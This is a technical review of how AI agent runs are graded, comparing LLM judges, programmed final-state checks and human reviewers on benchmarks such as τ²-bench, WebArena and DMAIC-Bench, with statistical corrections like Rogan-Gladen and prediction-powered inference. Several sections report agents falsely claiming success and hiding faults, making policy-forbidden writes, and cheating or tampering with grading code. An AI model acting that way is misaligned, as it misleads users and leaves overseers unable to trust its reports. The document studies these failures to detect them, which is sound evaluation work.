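### When 80 per cent agreement means nothing

Suppose two reviewers label 100 runs and agree on 80 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Runs each reviewer passes | Both pass | They disagree | Both fail | Chance agreement | Kappa |
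|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

In the second case, each reviewer fails 10 runs, but they never fail the same one. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. These labels would be useless for testing whether a judge can detect bad runs, because the reviewers don't agree on any bad run.

Ma and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with a second judge, which checked whether the model playing the user had behaved plausibly. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 77 per cent of runs, but kappa was only 0.14. The annotator had failed the simulated user in 10 of the 100 runs. The judge caught 4 of those and failed another 17 that the annotator had passed. Ma and colleagues found that excluding runs with a bad simulated user did not change the ranking of the agents, but they used the same judge to identify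 those runs.

When bad runs are rare, the team can label extra runs from the groups most likely to contain them. It should then report the full counts beside kappa, because a kappa from such a sample doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

### What experts found that automatic graders got wrong

In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) built coding tests from past software changes at Meta. A language model grades the agent's code by comparing it with the change Meta's developers made. Three engineers reviewed 58 of the model's verdicts and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all 5 wrong verdicts, the model failed code that should have passed, on tasks whose descriptions left out details from the original change, so the remedy is to rewrite the tasks rather than replace the grader.

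The engineers rated none of the passes as wrong, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because only one engineer reviewed each task, and the engineers could see the models' names and the grader's reasoning. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the ratings in the grader's favour.

Peng and colleagues ran a more careful review, which changed the meaning of their main result. DMAIC-Bench tests agents on industrial quality analysis, where an early check often decides whether later work is valid. If the check shows that a gauge is too imprecise, for example, the agent should not draw conclusions from the gauge's readings. The automatic scorer marks an agent wrong for running a forbidden analysis, even if the agent's report ignores the result.

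Experts certified in this kind of analysis read the reports for 40 decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course, and 20 where it should have carried on. The scorer had marked 32 of the 40 as wrong. In 17 of these, the report relied on invalid evidence, but in the other 15, the agent had withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. The experts also found that in 6 of the 20 cases where the agent was right to continue, the report claimed more than the evidence supported, a fault the scorer could not detect.

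| | Correct when the agent should stop or change course | Correct when it should continue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scorer | 17% | 90% | 73 points |
| Experts | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The percentages in the first column are weighted to represent all such decisions by the 11 agents in the review. Agents are worse at stopping than at continuing by both measures, but the gap is almost three times as large in the scorer's figures as in the experts'. The two sets of figures answer different questions, and the experts' matter more to a manager who acts only on the final report.

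METR studied whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests is good enough to use. Four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, most of which had passed the tests, and said whether they would merge (accept) each one into the project. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent.

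METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that 68 per cent, its standard for a good contribution, so a model with a rate of 34 per cent would score 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

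METR also estimated the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68 per cent, which is based on only 47 changes. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would have raised the standard unfairly.

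The study does not show that agents cannot write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. The newest of the five models dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

### The limits of human review

Careful labelling takes a long time (OSWorld-Pro's annotation took 5,000 hours), and the longest transcripts are too long for anyone to read in full. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation of AI research agents that generated almost 13 million tokens. One person would need about 650 hours to read it once, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full, only the start and end of others, and about five turns on either side of a moment of interest.

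Tired reviewers become less consistent, and Anthropic lists fatigue and uneven coverage among the weaknesses of reading transcripts by hand. An evaluator can shuffle the order of the runs, keep sessions short, and show each reviewer a few runs twice to see whether the verdicts change. METR's maintainers saw several attempts at the same issue, so METR checked whether they became stricter or more lenient as they went on, and found no sign that they did.

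Reviewers can also misjudge work in their own field. When Peng and colleagues recalculated the figures in the agents' reports, they found two gauge studies that gave a third of the correct value. A reader is unlikely to spot such an error without a reference answer or a program that repeats the calculation. Experienced reviewers may also apply familiar standards instead of the official ones. In a private collection of 155 industrial projects, one of the criteria that DMAIC-Bench enforces was applied in only 16 of 63 gauge studies. The evaluator therefore has to tell reviewers which standard to use.

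Competent reviewers who have read the same instructions still disagree sometimes. One of the gauges in DMAIC-Bench scored 4.82 on a measure where the standard requires at least 5. Two experts thought the margin too narrow to rule out a limited analysis, and the third would not decide either way. METR's maintainers rated the human-written changes as 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable on average, yet rejected almost a third of them, so much of their disagreement with the original decisions was probably about finishing touches. Reviewers of customer-service runs also disagree about whether an agent complied with a written policy. A team can report both the share of runs that every reviewer passed and the share that at least one passed, which is more honest than reporting a single figure.

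### Search and summary tools

Software can help reviewers decide which transcripts to read, most simply by searching for words. After finding the refusals in Cybench, Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed clear refusals that used none of those words, so they could not tell from its count how common refusals were.

A language model can search by meaning instead. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses models to look for cheating in its evaluations because it has too many transcripts for people to read. Docent, a tool described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, answers a question about each transcript separately, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. It then groups the answers by cause.

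Summaries can reveal patterns that a person reading a few dozen runs would miss. *Gym-Anything* (2026) used a model to summarise 2,981 runs and find recurring behaviour. Failed logins and unreachable services took up 23 per cent of the steps in failed runs and 4 per cent in successful ones. Reviewers can use this finding to choose which runs to open, though it does not prove that these problems caused the failures.

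Other tools make a single long run easier to follow. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns a programming agent's transcript into a graph of its working phases, and the reviewer can open any step to read the original. Transect places events, token use and a model's labels on one timeline and links each label to the passage it is based on. In the 13-million-token evaluation, it showed that the agents spent most of their effort on routine operations and writing the paper, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses.

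All of these results depend on choices made by whoever runs the tool. Pilditch and colleagues warn that two people may reach different conclusions from the same transcript because evaluators can choose the questions, the categories and the model. Transect keeps the task description and behaviour categories in a file that others can reuse, but the model and analysis settings are specified separately, so a team should publish those too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which released the tool, says in its announcement of *Transect* (2026) that reviewers need to check how the analysis was made as well as the passages that support it.

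Peng and colleagues tested how far models can replace human readers by having three models answer the experts' questions about the same 60 decisions. Where the agent should have stopped or changed course, the experts found that 45 per cent of the reports relied on invalid evidence. The models' estimates were 30, 52 and 72 per cent, so none could be trusted without correction. However, all three models agreed in 34 of the 60 cases, and 88 per cent of those answers matched the experts'. A team could accept the unanimous answers and send the rest to people, which would cut the reading by more than half, but about one in eight accepted answers would be wrong.

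Reviewers can reject a false alarm by following the link to the original passage, but this won't help them find faults that the tool never flagged, so they should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs. If they read 60 and find no faults, up to about 5 per cent of the unflagged runs could still be faulty. Reviewers should record their verdicts before looking at any summary, because it may lead them to repeat the tool's mistakes.

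## Where final-state checks, judges and reviewers disagree

An evaluator has to apply several kinds of grader to the same runs to find out which failures a team would miss by relying on one kind. Im ran each of 90 τ²-bench tasks (50 airline, 40 retail) 24 times, using agents built on gpt-4.1 or gpt-4.1-mini. Four automatic graders then scored all 2,160 runs: the benchmark's final-state check, an LLM judge (gpt-4.1-mini) given neither the ground truth nor the policy, the same judge with the policy in its prompt, and an *expected-write rule*. The rule uses no model and only compares whether the task called for a write with whether the agent made one.

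### A consistent judge that misses most failures

The judge graded every run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the final-state check on only 56.2 per cent of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the check failed (92.3 per cent), and failed only 17 runs that the check passed.

A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the check 53.4 per cent of the time, so this judge did barely better. Cohen's kappa from the same counts is about 0.07. A team that tested the judge only by rerunning it on the same cases would have thought it reliable.

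To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs. They saw the policy, the transcript and the tool results, but no grader's verdict and no reference answer. They answered three questions about each run:

1. Did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse an illegitimate one?
2. Did it comply with the policy?
3. Did it make the right decision about writing, by making a write that was needed or withholding one that was not?

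They then settled their disagreements. The table shows how often each grader matched the final labels, with the results weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. The last two columns give errors on the first question as shares of all runs.

| Grader | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on writing | Bad runs passed | Good runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
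| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Expected-write rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

About 43 per cent of runs were bad, and the judge passed roughly nine in ten of them. The final-state check passed about 16 per cent of the bad runs and failed about 20 per cent of the good ones. Even so, it matched the final labels on the first question almost as often as the two reviewers had matched each other (84.2 per cent, unweighted).

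### What the expected-write rule can detect

The expected-write rule fails any run with a forbidden or missing write and passes all others. The Sanchez cancellation fails because its reference contains no write.

The labelled runs included 11 forbidden writes, and the rule caught them all. This was guaranteed because Im counted a run only if the reviewers judged the decision wrong *and* the agent had made a write in a task whose reference had none, which is what the rule tests. The final-state check also failed all 11 runs.

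Of all 53 wrong decisions about writing, the rule caught 24, which were the 11 forbidden writes and 13 missing ones. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent had made an expected write but got the details or the timing wrong. The rule also wrongly failed 6 of the 67 runs in which the decision was right.

A live service has no reference answers, so Im suggests specifying for each type of request whether a write should follow. This would work for questions about baggage rules, which never need a write, but not for cancellations, because the airline allows some and forbids others. For cancellations, a team needs a program that looks up the booking and applies the policy, like the programs used to find hidden violations.

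### Stronger judges and stricter judges

The small judge might have failed because Im had shortened long transcripts, including 57 of the 120 labelled ones. Im therefore repeated the grading with complete transcripts and also tried two stronger models.

| Grader | Agreement on the task | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
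| gpt-4.1-mini with the policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with the policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Expected-write rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Final-state check | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Complete transcripts made almost no difference to the small judge. Sol was clearly better but still passed more than half of the forbidden writes. With the policy in its prompt, Sol caught them all but also rejected 40 of the 55 runs the reviewers considered fully correct, so a team using it this way would have to recheck most of its good runs.

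Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found a similar trade-off when they upgraded an existing judge of web agents from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. On 140 labelled runs, the share of bad runs the judge passed fell from 45 to 10 per cent, but the share of good runs it failed rose from 24 to 44 per cent. The upgrade was a clearer improvement on a second set of 106 runs, where the share of bad runs passed fell from 60 to 28 per cent and the share of good runs failed rose only from 12 to 18 per cent.

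They also designed a judge that writes its criteria before it sees the run, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It passed only 1 per cent of bad runs in the first set and 8 per cent in the second, which shows that LLM judges are not always lenient, but it failed nearly a third of the good runs in both sets.

### Policy compliance and the limits of the study

None of Im's graders did better on policy compliance than answering "compliant" every time, which matches 68.8 per cent of the labels. Sol, when given the policy, matched 46.0 per cent.

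The compliance labels are also the least reliable. The reviewers' kappa was 0.306 on compliance, compared with 0.686 on whether the agent handled the task correctly and 0.477 on the decision about writing. The reviewers had also agreed to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, so a judge that objected to a skipped check would probably be marked wrong if the final state complied. The result is weak evidence that graders cannot detect breaches of policy. It may mean only that "Did the agent follow the policy?" is too broad to grade as one question.

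The findings on forbidden writes rest on only 11 cases. A judge that passed 6 of the 11 could plausibly pass anywhere from 23 to 83 per cent of such runs in general. The agents used models from April 2025, and newer ones may fail differently. All the judges came from OpenAI.

The two annotators were Im and a coworker, but the main results on task handling and writing held when Im used only the labels on which both had agreed independently.

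This weakness also matters more when an agent has to refuse more often. Without added safeguards, the agents in Im's tests made forbidden writes in 19.3 per cent of airline runs but only 0.8 per cent of retail runs.

### When the check rejects good work

On web tasks, final-state checks can reject far more good work. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. The benchmarks' own checks accepted only 55.9 per cent of the runs the experts considered successful. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the check rejected the run because it required the park's name alone.

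None of the 12 LLM judges was reliable either. The judge that was most often right when it passed a run, based on GPT-4o, passed 83.1 per cent of the successful runs, but 30.2 per cent of the runs it passed were failures. The table shows each agent's success rate on the WebArena tasks according to the experts, this judge and the benchmark's check.

| Agent's model | Experts | LLM judge | Benchmark's check |
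|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

A team can still choose between agents using a grader that overrates them all by the same amount, but this judge overrated GPT-4o by about 8 percentage points and Qwen by 19. As a result, it ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The check underrated both agents but also ranked Qwen higher.

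Lù and colleagues found that judges often accepted the agent's account of what it had done. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent added it to the cart, reported that it had found the product and stopped. The judge passed the run and wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

Checks still reject good runs by newer agents. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rejected runs of a GPT-5.5 agent that attempted 165 web tasks under four set-ups. The check had accepted 192 runs and rejected 468, and the reviewers found 47 successes among those rejected. Counting these successes raised the success rate in the best set-up from 30.9 to 38.2 per cent.

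If all 192 accepted runs truly succeeded, the check rejected about 20 per cent of successful runs, roughly the same share as the final-state check in Im's study. However, Gan and colleagues reviewed only the runs the check rejected, so their audit could raise the scores but not lower them.

In AgentRewardBench, checks rejected 44 per cent of the runs that experts had labelled as successes, but this figure may be too high because some of the labels may be wrong. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs labelled as successes and considered 8 of them failures. If the same proportion of all the labelled successes were failures, and the checks had rejected all of those failures, the checks would have accepted about 76 per cent of the real successes instead of 56. This is a rough upper limit from a small sample, and Rosset and colleagues applied their own definition of success.

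They also have evidence that reviewers overlook failures. Annotators first labelled web runs on their own, then saw the new judge's verdict and reasons. The annotators changed 16.6 per cent of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some of those changes probably corrected oversights, but others may have been made because the judge's explanation sounded confident.

### Agents that claim success falsely

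An agent can fail a task and still confidently report that it is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failures among 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by eight models. Advani called a failure a *false success* if the agent's last message said that something had been done, such as a refund being processed, and admitted no failure. False successes made up 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks, 47 per cent in retail and 3 per cent in telecoms. Across models, the share ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

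The customer in the telecoms tasks also has tools and can see whether a repair worked, which might discourage false claims. But telecoms had only 15 cases, and there was no other setting of this kind to compare them with.

The percentages show how often a failed run ended with a confident claim. The share that ended with an untrue claim may be lower, because the label can also apply to true claims. For example, if an agent makes a forbidden cancellation and then says "Your reservation has been cancelled", the run gets the label even though the agent did cancel the reservation. A person read 100 of the labelled runs and confirmed the label for 92, but was classifying how the agent closed the conversation, not checking whether its claim was true.

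Advani tested whether judges could tell these runs from real successes, using five models and five prompts. He measured AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. It scored 0.58 with the message included, which suggests the confident wording misled it. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

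A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. Advani also reports that when each method flags 10 per cent of runs, the classifier finds 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge only 13 per cent. That comparison is unfair because false successes made up about 7 per cent of the classifier's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. With that many false successes, even a perfect judge could find only about a fifth of them by flagging 10 per cent of runs.

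The AUROC scores do not depend on the mix of runs in this way, so they are better evidence that the classifier was more accurate. But its AUROC was only about 0.7 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so each service would need its own labelled examples.

Judges can do much better on a different kind of task. In *EVIDENT* (2026), three judges sorted 126 runs by agents that operate software through its screens into four outcomes, one of which was "hallucinated success". The judges matched human labels 88 to 92 per cent of the time, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.87. The judges and the people used the same criteria, which covered both task completion and the evidence for a result. Advani's judges mostly answered a single question about completion.

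A more direct method compares the agent's claim with the outcome. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran each benchmark task's grading program on the agent's saved work and counted a claim of success as false only if the program confirmed the failure. Rerunning the program avoids blaming an agent for a score that was recorded wrongly, but it cannot correct a check that is too narrow.

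Across 97 professional tasks, the method confirmed 17 false claims by Claude Opus 5, 40 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Just over half of Sonnet's were overstatements not tied to a specific defect, while 38 of Sol's 40 hid a concrete fault such as a missing file or a wrong value. Every model tested also made false claims in some runs that received full marks.

A live service usually has no grading program to rerun, but a team can still check an agent's specific claims. If an agent says it refunded $40, the payment records show whether it did. This check doesn't need a reference answer because it only tests whether the refund happened, not whether it should have.

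### Which grader detects which failure

The table applies when the final-state check has a correct reference, the judge reads the full transcript, and the reviewer has the policy and the system's records. The entries in the judge's column depend most on the judge's model and prompt.

| What happened | Final-state check | Expected-write rule | LLM judge | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a forbidden write | Detects it | Detects it | Weaker models miss nearly all; a stronger one missed 6 of 11 | Can detect it, though reviewers sometimes disagree |
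| The agent left out a required write | Detects it | Detects it | Often misses it if the agent claims success | Can detect it |
| The agent made an expected write with the wrong details | Detects it | Misses it | Unreliable | Can detect it by comparing the request with the record |
| The agent skipped a required check but reached the right state | Misses it | Misses it | Can detect it if told to check every step | Can detect it, but slowly |
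| The agent claimed to have done something it had not | Fails the run if the state is wrong, but does not identify the claim | Detects only a missing write | Unreliable without specific criteria and evidence | Can detect it by checking the records |
| The agent did the task in an unexpected but acceptable way | May wrongly fail it | Rarely fails it | Usually accepts it, but strict judges often do not | Usually accepts it |

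## Combining the three kinds of grader at scale

Each kind of grader misses some failures that another detects, and people can read only a small share of an agent's runs. A team therefore has to decide which graders to use on which runs, and combine their verdicts into a success rate that accounts for the LLM judge's errors.

### Dividing the work

Anthropic recommends programs where possible, LLM judges where necessary, and human graders sparingly for extra validation. This order also runs from the lowest cost to the highest. A programmed check, once written, costs almost nothing per run. The LLM judges described so far cost from a quarter of a cent for a customer-service run to 82 cents for a long desktop run. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, report that an expert review commonly costs several dollars in healthcare, law and finance. For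 a service with 2,000 runs a week, a judge at 3 cents a run would cost $60 a week. Reviewers at $5 a run would cost $10,000 a week to read every run, or $500 to read 100.

A workable division looks like this:

1. Programs grade every run. They compare the final state with the reference if there is one, apply the rules on required and forbidden calls, and log every write.
2. A judge grades what nobody can program, such as whether an explanation was clear or whether the tool results support the agent's claims.
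3. People label a random sample of runs, including some that every other grader passed.
4. People also read runs on which the graders conflict.

Conflicts between the program and the judge help find faults in the graders, but only the random sample shows how often the agent and the judge each make mistakes. The sample can also catch faults that both the program and the judge miss, since these produce no conflict.

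A poor judge may produce too many conflicts to read. In Im's study, the judge and the final-state check disagreed on 946 runs, and the judge alone had passed nearly all of them. A team with similar results could read a random sample of the runs that only the judge passed, and all of the few that only the check passed.

Im suggests a cheaper routine for new versions of an agent. The team runs its tasks on every version, a program regrades the stored transcripts, and people review only the tasks whose verdict has changed. Some verdicts will change by chance between runs, and the routine cannot reveal a fault that the program missed in both versions. Im did not test any rule that combines a judge with a programmed check, so the argument for dividing the work this way is based on how each grader performs alone.

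### Failures that should block a pass

Anthropic describes three ways to combine graders on one task. A run may have to pass every grader, reach a weighted total, or meet a mix of the two requirements. With a weighted total alone, a run can pass despite a serious fault. Suppose the final state is worth 40 points, following the policy rules 30 and the judge's score for communication 30, and a run needs 65 points to pass. An agent that politely refunds the right amount without verifying the customer's identity loses the 30 policy points but still passes with 70.

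The mixed method avoids this by failing some runs outright and applying the weighted score to the rest. For a customer-service agent, the following should fail a run whatever the judge says:

- a write that the policy forbids, or a change to a record that has nothing to do with the request
- a required write that is missing or has the wrong details
- a write made before a compulsory check, such as verifying identity
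- a claim to have done something that the system's records contradict
- an attempt to read or change the answers, the tests or the grading code.

Forbidden writes are the best evidence for this rule, because Im's small judge passed nearly all of them and a simple program caught every one.

A check should fail runs automatically only if it rarely rejects good ones. In Im's study, the expected-write rule rejected good runs less often than the final-state check did. Checks that match the text of an answer reject far more good runs on some web tasks, so a failed text match should lead to a second review. A judge's "fail" should also lead to a second review unless the team has measured a low false-alarm rate on its own runs.

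Failing a run is a separate decision from blocking a release. Anthropic distinguishes tests of new abilities, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which cover what the agent could already do and should pass nearly every time. A team might block a release after a single forbidden write in the regression tests but accept a low score on difficult new tasks. As the agent improves, those new tasks can become regression tests.

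### Before release and in live use

Before release, the team writes the tasks, so it can also write the reference answers. In live use, the requests come from customers, and usually nobody has recorded the correct result. Anthropic lists this lack of ground truth as a weakness of monitoring a live service, along with problems reaching users before the team knows about them.

Some programmed checks still work without a reference, such as applying the cancellation policy to a booking or comparing a claimed refund with the payment records. But they don't measure whether the agent understood what the customer wanted, so the judge and the reviewers have more to grade than before release.

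Anthropic advises teams to go through user feedback constantly, read a sample of transcripts every week, and save formal studies with trained raters for calibrating judges and grading subjective work. Feedback can reveal problems nobody expected, but few users give any, and they mostly report severe problems, so teams can't calculate a failure rate from it. Comparing two versions of the agent on real traffic measures what happens to users, but it takes days or weeks. Once reviewers have confirmed a live failure, the team can write a test task and a reference for it, then test the next version on that case before release.

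A live service can also check each write before it happens and block the bad ones. These safeguards need testing as much as any other grader. Im gave τ²-bench agents up to three safeguards: a model that checked the evidence before a write, a request to the agent to correct a rejected write, and a handover to a person. The safeguards did not reduce forbidden writes by a statistically significant amount. In one retail run, the checking model rejected a valid request because it received only the first 800 characters of a tool result, and the order status came at character 950. Im did not measure how many runs this fault affected.

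### Correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors

The simplest figure to report is the share of runs that the judge passed. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends grading many questions automatically rather than a few by hand, even if each automatic grade is slightly less reliable. This is good advice when the errors are random, because they tend to cancel out. If the judge is too lenient, grading more runs makes the pass rate more precise but leaves it too high.

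The team can correct the figure if it knows three numbers:

- *p*, the share of all runs that the judge passes
- *q1*, the judge's *sensitivity*, which is the share of good runs it passes
- *q0*, its *specificity*, which is the share of bad runs it fails (its recall, as earlier sections use the word).

Let *t* be the true share of good runs. The judge passes a share q1 of the good runs and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the bad ones, so:

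p = q1 × t + (1 − q0) × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives p = (1 − q0) + t × (q0 + q1 − 1), and therefore:

t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

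Suppose a judge passes 80 per cent of runs, and labelled runs show that it passes 95 per cent of good runs and fails 60 per cent of bad ones. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of the share of good runs is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. In 1,000 runs, about 727 would be good and 273 bad. The judge would pass 691 of the good runs and 109 of the bad ones, 800 in total. The correction doesn't show which of those 800 are bad, so it can't replace the checks that fail individual runs.

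This judge's raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 89 per cent and too low when the true rate is above that. If 95 per cent of runs were good, the judge would pass only 92 per cent of all runs. The raw pass rate also understates improvements, since a real gain of 10 percentage points raises it by only 5.5.

A common mistake is to select runs for labelling according to the judge's verdict and then count the labels as if the sample were random. In the earlier example, a judge passed 900 runs and failed 100, and reviewers labelled 50 from each group. They found 2 bad runs among the passes and 40 among the failures. Direct counting gives q0 = 40/42 and q1 = 48/58, and the formula returns a pass rate of 109 per cent. Weighting by group size gives q0 = 80/116 and q1 = 864/884, and the estimate becomes 88.4 per cent, which agrees with the 11.6 per cent of bad runs calculated earlier.

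### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the pass rate without estimating q0 and q1. People label a random sample of the runs, and the team measures how far the judge's pass rate on that sample differs from theirs:

estimate = judge's rate on all runs + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people pass 70 per cent of the sample, while the judge passes 79 per cent of the same sample and 80 per cent of all runs. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 9 points too high, so the estimated pass rate for all runs is 80 − 9 = 71 per cent.

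The same sum can start from the people's figure. The judge passed slightly fewer runs in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average, so PPI raises the people's 70 per cent by 1 point. If the judge is poor, this adjustment is mostly noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies it by a weight:

estimate = 70 + weight × (80 − 79)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ calculates the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance. This weight approaches 0 as the judge's verdicts become unrelated to the human labels, so with enough labels PPI++ is never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

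### Which method gives the narrower interval

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. The proof assumes that the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs being graded. The table applies their formulas to the judge in the Rogan-Gladen example, assuming a true pass rate of 73 per cent, 200 randomly chosen labelled runs and 1,000 other runs that only the judge graded.

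| Method | 95% interval | Number of labels alone that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | ±2.5 points, centred 7 points too high | |
| Labels alone | ±6.2 points | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±9.2 points | 91 |
| PPI | ±5.8 points | 230 |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 points | 291 |

In this case a team that used Rogan-Gladen would do worse than one that ignored its judge. The formula for the variance shows why:

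variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here n is the number of runs that only the judge graded, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of labelled bad and good runs. Grading more runs with the judge shrinks only the first term. Even a million runs would narrow the interval from ±9.2 to just ±8.0 points, because the other two terms depend on the labels. The formula divides all three terms by (q0 + q1 − 1)², which is 0.30 for this judge.

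The methods rank in the same order on real data. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, with about 40 to 50 labels for each pair of models. The 90 per cent intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, and an interval 96 points wide is almost uninformative. The judges were weak, with q0 + q1 between 1.14 and 1.46, and better judges would narrow the gap between the methods.

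Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the share of good runs differs between the labelled runs and the runs being graded. This happens when a team deliberately labels extra bad runs, or when the agent has improved since the labelling. Suppose half of the labelled runs are good. The judge in the example would pass 67.5 per cent of them, so PPI would subtract 17.5 points from the judge's 80 per cent pass rate and estimate 62.5 per cent, although the true rate is 73. Rogan-Gladen would still give 73, because it uses the judge's error rates on good and bad runs separately. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The advantage holds only if those error rates are the same in both sets of runs.

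### How many labels a judge saves

Merad and colleagues tested PPI++ on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts have labelled as safe or risky. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified 65.5 per cent as risky, while the experts classified 52.5 per cent as risky. The researchers hid all but 100 of the labels, estimated the risky share, and repeated this 1,000 times. Adding the judge's verdicts made the confidence intervals 16 to 20 per cent narrower than with the 100 labels alone, which matches the precision of 143 to 157 expert labels. At $5 a label, that would save roughly $215 to $285 in labelling, while 568 judge calls at 3 cents each would cost $17.

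The number of labels a judge saves depends on the correlation r between its verdicts and the labels. With a simple random sample and an unlimited number of judged runs, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1 / (1 − r²). The R-Judge correlation was about 0.59, so without a better sampling method, 100 labels could be as informative as about 153 at most. In a simulation by Merad and colleagues, 500 labels and 1,000 judged runs were as informative as about 1,100 labels when the correlation was 0.9, but the judge added almost nothing when it was 0.1.

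Merad and colleagues got their narrowest intervals by dividing the conversations into five subject areas and labelling more of them in the areas where the judge's verdicts varied most. Labelling more of the conversations on which the judge reported low confidence worked slightly less well. Both methods require the team to record each run's chance of selection and account for it in the estimate.

The Rogan-Gladen correction saves labels only if the judge is fairly accurate. If q0 and q1 are equal, both must be above about 0.85, according to Lee and colleagues' formula. At 0.90, the judge helps only when the true pass rate is between 17 and 83 per cent, so it would not help with an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time. None of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

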